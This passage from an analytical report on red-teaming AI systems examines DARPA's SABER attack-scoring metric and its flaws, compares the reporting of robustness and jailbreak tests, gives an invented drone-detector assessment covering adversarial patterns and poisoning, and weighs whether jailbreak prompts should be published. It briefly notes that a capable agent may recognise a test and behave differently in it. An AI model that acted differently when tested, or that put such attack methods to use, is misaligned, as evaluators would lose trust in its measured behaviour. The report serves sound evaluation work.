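If the 24 months began on 1 February, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the red team should have finished three of its four experiments by the end of November. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. These dates are inferred from the contracts and the published plan, not from an announced timetable.

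DARPA had published no SABER results by early December 2026. The lack of results is weak evidence about how the tests are going, because participants need the agency's permission to publish and expect to handle material classified up to Secret. On its *SABER* programme page, the agency still described adversarial attacks on AI as not "practically demonstrated in operational settings". So far, SABER has added a test design to the public evidence but no measurements.

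### The SABER metric

DARPA scores the red team with one number, which the slides call $R$:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The solicitation also counts the time and cost of delivering the attack. The weights $\theta_P$, $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ sum to one and set how much each part matters. A higher $R$ means a more effective red team.

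Take weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.2$. If the attack leaves the vehicle at 60% of its normal speed, then $P = 0.6$ and

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3 + 0.125 + 0.05} = \frac{1}{0.475} \approx 2.11$$

A better attack that leaves it at 40% gives $R = 1/0.375 \approx 2.67$, an increase of about 27%. DARPA wants $R$ to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine, so this improvement would meet the first two targets but not the last.

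The team could also meet all three targets without slowing the vehicle any further. With $P$ fixed at 0.6, $R$ rises by 40% if $T$ and $C$ together fall from 0.7 to about 0.16. That would be an achievement, since more adversaries can carry out a cheap, quick attack. But a reader who sees only "40% more effective" cannot tell whether the vehicle went slower or the attack became cheaper.

The formula has a stranger property. A red team that does nothing spends no time or money and leaves performance unchanged, so $P = 1$, $T = 0$ and $C = 0$. With the weights above, it scores $R = 2$. An attack that cuts the vehicle's speed by 30%, with the same time and cost as before, scores only 1.90. An attack beats doing nothing only if

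$$\theta_P (1 - P) > \theta_T T + \theta_C C$$

DARPA could avoid this by scoring only attacks that cause some minimum loss.

The choice of weights can determine which attack scores highest. Suppose a printed patch is quick and cheap but does moderate damage, with $P = 0.7$ and $T = C = 0.1$. Breaking into the training database is slow and expensive but does more damage, with $P = 0.3$, $T = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$. With the weights above, the patch scores 2.50 and the break-in 1.74. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the break-in scores 2.44 and the patch 1.72. Either set of weights can be right, because a patrol with an hour to prepare should prefer a different attack from a state with a year.

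DARPA may change the weights between the ground vehicle and the drone, so the two exercises' scores may not be comparable. DARPA also chooses how to scale $T$ and $C$. A $100,000 attack has $C = 0.2$ if the maximum cost is $500,000 and $C = 0.8$ if it is $125,000. DARPA will settle the scaling after each baseline experiment, which is reasonable as long as nobody adjusts it later.

The agency says it designed the metric to bring out a range of trade-offs, not a single solution. Reporting $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately for every attack would do this better than $R$ does, and would let readers apply their own weights.

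### Two problems in the slides

Bastian's slides define $P$ as $N/B$, where $B$ is the system's performance without an attack and $N$ is its performance under attack. For the ground vehicle, both are average speeds. For the drone, however, the slides list mission success rate as $B$ and mission *failure* rate as $N$, so $P$ rises when the drone fails more often under attack.

For example, a drone normally completes 80% of its missions. One attack lowers this to 40% and a stronger one lowers it to 20%.

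| | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate under attack | 40% | 20% |
| $P$ from success rates | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $R$ from success rates | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| $P$ with failure rate as $N$ | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| $R$ with failure rate as $N$ | 1.82 | 1.48 |

If the formula uses the failure rate, the red team's score falls as its attack improves, and an attack that stopped every mission would give $P = 1.25$, which is outside the permitted range. The solicitation, which takes precedence over other programme documents, instead defines $P$ as a ratio of the same performance measure with and without the attack, and sets the red team the goal of reducing the drone's success rate. The entry in the slides is probably a mistake, in which someone wrote down the rate the red team wants to increase instead of the drone's success rate under attack.

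The other problem is that the slides call $1/R$ a proxy for "operational security risk". In the earlier example, $1/R$ is 0.475 when the vehicle keeps 60% of its speed and 0.375 when it keeps 40%. The supposed risk therefore falls as the attack does more damage, and it also falls if the attack becomes cheaper. The solicitation instead describes the metric as a measure of the government team's performance, which is much closer to what the formula calculates.

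$R$ itself would at least rise with risk, but it would still be a poor measure of it. $R$ doesn't account for how likely an adversary is to attack or how much harm a failed mission would do. It also depends on the red team's skill. If a vehicle's score rises from 2.1 to 2.9 over nine months, the red team may have become more skilled while the vehicle stayed just as vulnerable. Likewise, a low score could mean a resistant vehicle or a weak team.

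The same dependence makes it harder to test SABER's main hypothesis, that a red team with the new tools can assess systems more effectively than a team without them. By month nine the team will have better tools, but it will also have spent eight months learning about the same vehicle. If the team repeated some of the month-one attacks at the end with the old tools, the results would help separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of experience.

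### How much a week of trials can show

A week on a range produces few runs, and weather or a breakdown can leave even fewer. Suppose the drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 10 of 20 under attack. Then $P = 0.625$, with a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 1.02. With the earlier weights, time and cost, the estimate of $R$ is 2.05, but it could lie between about 1.5 and 2.7. The 10% and 20% improvements that DARPA wants to detect fall well within that range, even before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline.

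Speed is easier to measure precisely, because each run yields a number instead of a pass or fail. Testers can also reduce noise by pairing each run under attack with one without it, on the same route within the same hour. They should randomize the order, or the attacked runs might all take place in the afternoon glare. For the drone, recording how far each mission got before it failed would provide more information per flight.

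Field trials allow only a small number of runs, which is a good reason to keep the cheaper steps. Testers can use a simulator to run an attack at hundreds of angles and light levels, find the conditions that matter, and then concentrate on those during the week at the range. If the simulator predicts a 40% loss of speed in fog and the real vehicle loses 10%, the testers should stop relying on the simulator's results for fog.

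### Tests that predict field performance

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research agenda published in June 2026, considers whether test results predict what happens in use. DARPA runs the AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation and CAISI to connect university researchers with government and leading AI companies. The agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight of those companies and AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It sets problems for researchers and does not report experiments.

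Its section on controlling AI agents says current tests "do not credibly predict real-world performance". One reason is that fixed tests leave out the complexity of real operations. Another is that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which SABER's vehicles are unlikely to do. DARPA wants testers to disturb the agent's surroundings during a task and watch how it responds, in settings where its actions have consequences. It also wants estimates of both average performance and the risk of rare, catastrophic failures.

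The part on adversarial robustness covers much of what SABER leaves out. It calls for models that tolerate poisoned training data, defences that adjust to an adversary who keeps probing, groups of agents that keep working after an attacker takes over some members, and systems that learn safely while in use. Finally, DARPA wants a shared classification of attacks, uniform metrics for performance under adaptive attack, and repeatable tests whose results are credible enough for officials who certify high-stakes systems.

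Two of the agenda's aims conflict. Tests have to stay the same to be repeatable, but they also have to keep changing so that developers and agents cannot learn them. Testers could keep a fixed core for comparisons and add a secret set of attacks that they replace each time. They would still have to show that the old and new sets are equally difficult, for example by running both on a few unchanged systems.

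Researchers need results from both the laboratory and the field to show that a test predicts field performance. SABER will have only two vehicles, too few to show that systems that do well in the laboratory also do well outside it, but it could still compare many attacks on one vehicle. If the red team tried 20 attacks both in simulation and on the range, it could report how closely the two rankings agreed and how large the simulator's errors were. The team should record the simulator's predictions before the field runs and, as when checking a stand-in, include attacks that did poorly in simulation.

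## Reporting results so that they can be compared

An owner choosing between two detectors may have a test report on each, from different teams. The percentages are comparable only if both teams measured the same thing. Kratkiewicz and colleagues complained that the testing in many academic papers is ad hoc and hard to compare. Maple and colleagues say jailbreak results are hard to compare because of differences in hazards, prompts, attacks, models, judges and scoring rules. HarmBench uses trained classifiers as judges, JailbreakBench asks a language model whether the answer is safe, and StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. An attack with a 30% success rate on one of these benchmarks could have a rate of 10% or 50% on another.

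### What has to match

| Item | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Task | One team tests on cars, the other on cars and motorcycles |
| System boundary | One tests the detector alone, the other includes the tracker |
| Access | One has the weights, the other can only send queries |
| Attack set and version | One uses new prompts, the other a set that developers have trained on |
| Attack budget | One allows 100 queries per case, the other 1,000 |
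| Success criterion | One counts any leaked data, the other only a complete file |
| Judge | One searches for refusal phrases, the other uses human reviewers |
| Sample | One uses photographs taken at midday, the other at all hours |
| Clean baseline | One leaves out inputs the system gets wrong anyway, the other counts them as successful attacks |

A mismatch in a single reported item can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. In a hypothetical example, one laboratory tests detector A and another tests detector B, using the same attack and the same 1,000 photographs, each showing one vehicle. Without an attack, both detectors give every vehicle a confidence score above 0.5.

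The first laboratory counts a vehicle as hidden if the attack pushes its score below 0.5, and reports that the attack hid 40% of vehicles from A. The other laboratory sets the line at 0.25 and reports 30% for B. An owner with only these two figures would choose B. The full results point the other way:

| A vehicle counts as hidden if its score is below | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 30% |
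| 0.50 | 40% | 55% |

A does better on both criteria. If B's laboratory kept the scores, it can calculate the 55% without another test. A's laboratory may have to run its attack again to get the 22%, because many attacks stop searching once they succeed, which for A meant reaching any score below 0.5. Testers should therefore keep the raw outputs and record when each attack stopped.

Teams can also disagree in good faith about what counts as an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. If one team called this evasion and another called it normal use, their success rates would differ even if they had filmed the same people.

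Matched evaluations can sometimes use different attacks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), separates how evaluators score outputs from how they produce them. Scoring should always be the same, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of its ability. For the same reason, adaptive attacks may differ between systems. The attackers' skill is then the hardest thing to hold constant, so ideally the same team should attack both.

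### Versions, rivals and different missions

Comparing two versions of one system is the easiest case, because the tester can keep the old version and run every attack on both. Testers commonly make the mistake of reusing only the attacks designed for the old version. Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses can be short-lived in models that developers retrain often, and that attacks may not carry over between versions. Suppose an attack designed for version 1 succeeds 50% of the time on version 1 and 10% on version 2, but 45% on version 2 after testers spend a few days adapting it. The update made the system slightly more robust, but its main effect was to change which version of the attack works.

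A tester comparing rival systems often has different access to each. Suppose one supplier hands over its weights, and a white-box attack succeeds 60% of the time. Another supplier allows only queries, and a black-box attack succeeds 35% of the time. Comparing these rates directly would penalise the first supplier for cooperating. The tester should run the black-box attack on both systems, compare those results, and list white-box attacks on the second system as untested.

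Systems with different missions rarely have enough in common to be compared by a single score. An attack on the propaganda monitor distorts an estimate of public opinion, while an attack on a vehicle detector hides vehicles. The first attacker's budget is measured in altered characters and the second's in area of printed vinyl. Any formula that combined such results would have to weight each kind of failure by how much it matters, and the ranking would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever chose the weights.

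Assessors can still compare some things across missions, including each system's pattern of results on the grid of access levels and attack classes. If a fraud filter and a drone both fail only when the attacker has their weights, both owners should guard the weights closely. If the fraud filter also fails against attackers who know nothing about it, guarding its weights will not be enough.

Another is the budget at which the attack defeats the mission. Let $M(b)$ be mission performance under the best attack that a budget of $b$ can buy, and $M_{\min}$ the lowest performance the owner can accept. The budget at the threshold is then

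$$b^* = \min\{\, b : M(b) < M_{\min} \,\}$$

For example, a customs office might need to catch 95% of weapons, and an insurer might tolerate $50,000 a month in false claims. If a $40,000 attack pushes the customs office past its limit and a $300 attack does the same to the insurer, the insurer has the more urgent problem, even though the two limits are in different units. This comparison is valid only if the testers price staff time in the same way and both owners set their limits before seeing the results. A more generous limit will produce a reassuringly high $b^*$, even if the system is no more resilient.

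The figure testers measure is an upper bound on $b^*$, because a cleverer attacker might cross the limit for less with attacks they did not try. If nothing they tried for $60,000 crossed the limit, they should report that and not claim that $b^*$ is above $60,000.

Owners can also compare the share of applicable cells that nobody tested. For the customs office described earlier, it was 12 of 21, or 57%. This share measures how thorough the assessment was, so a robust system and a fragile one can have the same share.

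### A model report

The following one-page report is invented, as are the detector and all the numbers. The detector, Heron, is mounted on a drone and alerts forest rangers when it finds a truck used in illegal logging.

**Counter-AI assessment of Heron 2.1 (invented)**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | With its pattern filter on, Heron meets the rangers' requirement (70% of trucks found) against a pattern made without knowledge of the system. It fails against an attacker who has the weights and designs a pattern to beat the filter. |
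| Task | Find a parked truck with a covered load, by day, from up to 120 metres |
| System under test | Camera, filter and detector, but not the rangers who receive the alerts |
| Attacker | Loggers who want to hide a truck, with hidden-box or white-box access |
| Attacks | Hidden box: pattern prepared on two public detectors. White box: iterated search, run separately against Heron with and without the filter; best of ten designs, chosen on other photographs |
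| Attack budget | One printed pattern of up to 8 square metres; 5 working days and $2,000 |
| Success criterion | Heron finds the truck under a plain cover but not under the patterned one. "Finds" means a score of at least 0.4 and a box that overlaps the truck by at least half |
| Judge | A script; a person checked 100 of its verdicts and found no errors |
| Sample | 400 photographs from separate flights; 40 field passes for each cover, at separate sites; 100 flight hours for false alerts |
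| Budget at threshold | With the filter on, Heron finds 81% of trucks (77–85) under an adaptive pattern of 2 square metres and 63% (58–68) under one of 4 square metres, so detection falls below 70% somewhere in between |
| Untested | 15 of 17 applicable cells. Most serious gap: poisoning through the photographs that ranger posts send in for retraining |
| Interests | The supplier paid for the tests; the rangers chose the attacks and the 70% requirement |
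| Expires | When anyone retrains Heron or changes its filter, camera or score threshold, and after 12 months at the latest |

| Result, with 95% interval | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks found, plain cover | 91% (88–93) | 88% (84–91) |
| Trucks found, hidden-box pattern | 60% (55–65) | 83% (79–86) |
| Trucks found, adaptive white-box pattern | 13% (10–17) | 44% (39–49) |
| Success rate of the adaptive attack | 86% (82–89) | 50% (45–55) |
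| Field passes, truck found, plain cover | Untested | 88% (74–95) |
| Field passes, truck found, adaptive pattern | Untested | 55% (40–69) |
| False alerts per flight hour | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) |
| Processing time per image | 40 ms | 65 ms |

A ranger service that thinks the weights may leak should plan for the adaptive attack, which succeeds half the time even with the filter on. The filter also seems to miss a few undisguised trucks.

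Many reports leave out the data needed to tell whether those missed trucks reflect a real loss in performance or just chance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and cautions that two scores with overlapping intervals may not really differ.

That is good advice for results from separate samples, but it can hide a real difference when both results come from the same items. Heron's intervals on plain covers, 88–93% and 84–91%, overlap too, but both come from the same 400 photographs. Suppose that turning the filter on lost 12 trucks and gained none. If the filter had no real effect, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 12 going the same way would be $2 \times 0.5^{12}$, or about 0.05%. The loss is almost certainly real. To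 do this calculation, a reader needs the result for each photograph with and without the filter.

A report needs an expiry condition because retraining can change both the system's weaknesses and its performance when it is not under attack. A report on a system that learns continuously would be out of date within days. The system's owner could freeze a version for each assessment, or commission a new assessment whenever quick checks after an update give different results.

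### What the guidance asks for

The Pentagon manual mentioned earlier makes attacks a compulsory part of live fire testing. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook is only advice, written for government teams that test systems during development. It recommends involving testers from the start, writing testable requirements, and using mathematical proofs alongside physical trials. It warns that particular tests are hard to generalise from because models are sensitive to small changes in input and developers change their systems rapidly. This is a good argument for an expiry condition. The department left generative AI to later releases of the guidebook.

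ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks. A part published in 2023 deals with formal methods, which are used to prove that a network behaves as required within stated limits. Like certified defences, these proofs apply only to changes within those limits. The series is about the network, so a team that tests a whole system also has to describe its sensors, software and operators.

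For language models, the main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The draft deals mainly with what models can do, but many of its practices also suit robustness tests. It covers automated benchmarks, not human red teams or field trials.

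In a companion publication, AI 800-3, NIST recommends a family of statistical models that often give more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods. It demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks that measure ability rather than resistance to attack.

The International Network based its July 2026 document on AI 800-2 and explicitly left out red-team testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. NIST had said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the next one on 24 November. It is about uplift, meaning how much an AI system helps people do things they otherwise could not. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses.) Comments are open until 22 February 2027. A team that wants official advice on reporting an attack test therefore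 has to assemble it from several sources.

ISED's list is the most useful starting point. Evaluators who follow it state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the system, the uncertainty, how thoroughly people checked any automated judge, and any conflict of interest. They could do all of this and still leave out the attacker's access level, the clean baseline, the untested attacks and the expiry condition.

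Guidance on naming attacks is more developed. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, gives each technique an identifier, such as AML.T0015 for evading a model. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of their taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft adds an index of attacks on AI agents, and its indexes can be used to refer precisely to particular attacks.

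Identifiers help readers see when two teams tried the same kind of attack under different names. A one-step attack and a month-long search can share an identifier, so testers also need to report the software version, settings and budget to make their results comparable. ATLAS identifiers and NIST's index entries can change between editions, so testers should cite the edition too.

### How much to publish

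A full description of an attack test lets others repeat the test, but may also let them carry out the attack. MLCommons faced this problem with its jailbreak benchmark. It published the scoring rubric, the judge's measured error rates, each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap, and results for each hazard and attack category, averaged over all the models. Maple and colleagues withheld the prompts, code and names of the specific attacks, as well as the models, prompts and thresholds that make up the judge. They keep the complete records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

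There are two good arguments for withholding the prompts. All eight models have open weights, so nobody can recall or patch the copies already in circulation, and a prompt that works today will keep working on them. Developers could also train on published prompts, which would improve their scores without making their models safer. Maple and colleagues cite a finding that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. They treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm, which seems right for a category like indiscriminate weapons.

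But the benchmark contains no new techniques. MLCommons took its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker can already find most of them. The secrecy protects a ready-made, tested collection, which would mainly help attackers with little skill or time. JailbreakBench instead requires people who submit attacks to make them public, so that anyone can check the results.

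The case for hiding the judge is weaker, since knowing its thresholds would not help anyone build a weapon. A real concern is that a developer could tune a model to satisfy a known judge. But as described earlier, the judge's published error rates are incompatible with the benchmark's results, and outsiders cannot find out why without the responses and the judge's configuration. Review by a member organisation is better than none, but members have an interest in the benchmark's success, so MLCommons should let someone with no stake in it examine the judge.

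MLCommons kept some material secret for security reasons, but it withheld each model's results on individual hazards because it could not yet calculate margins of error that included the judge's mistakes. Child-safety experts had told the team that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. The decision was still defensible, because a wrong figure about a named model could do a lot of damage.

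ISED suggests reporting results in different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developers who have to fix the weaknesses. It also recommends keeping a large part of any test set private. NIST's AITE programme tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text. A similar service that tested systems against attacks would let owners compare systems without anyone publishing the attacks, provided the owners trusted the organisation running it.

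Testers can make private results easier to check at little risk. They can publish the outcome of every trial under a code number, so that others can compare results item by item, as with Heron's filter. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack files, a short string that would change if anyone altered them. A reviewer who later gets access to the files can then confirm that they are the ones the testers used. Once the testers replace an attack set, they can release the old one if it no longer works on systems in use.

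Military testers have stronger reasons for secrecy. An enemy who obtained a list of attacks that work on a drone in service would know how to defeat it, and even a list of untested cells would show where to start looking. But classification hides the results from other programmes that may be buying the same model, and from outside researchers who could spot a flawed test. It can also protect a supplier or an office from embarrassment. A second team with clearance could check the results independently by repeating a random sample of the attacks. The military could also publish its methods, along with results from an unclassified stand-in for the system.

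Withholding the method itself is harder to justify. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the US government had completed a framework for evaluating advanced models but had not released the document or its metrics. Some of the tests may well need to stay secret, but without the metrics, outsiders cannot tell whether two models evaluated under the framework faced the same test.
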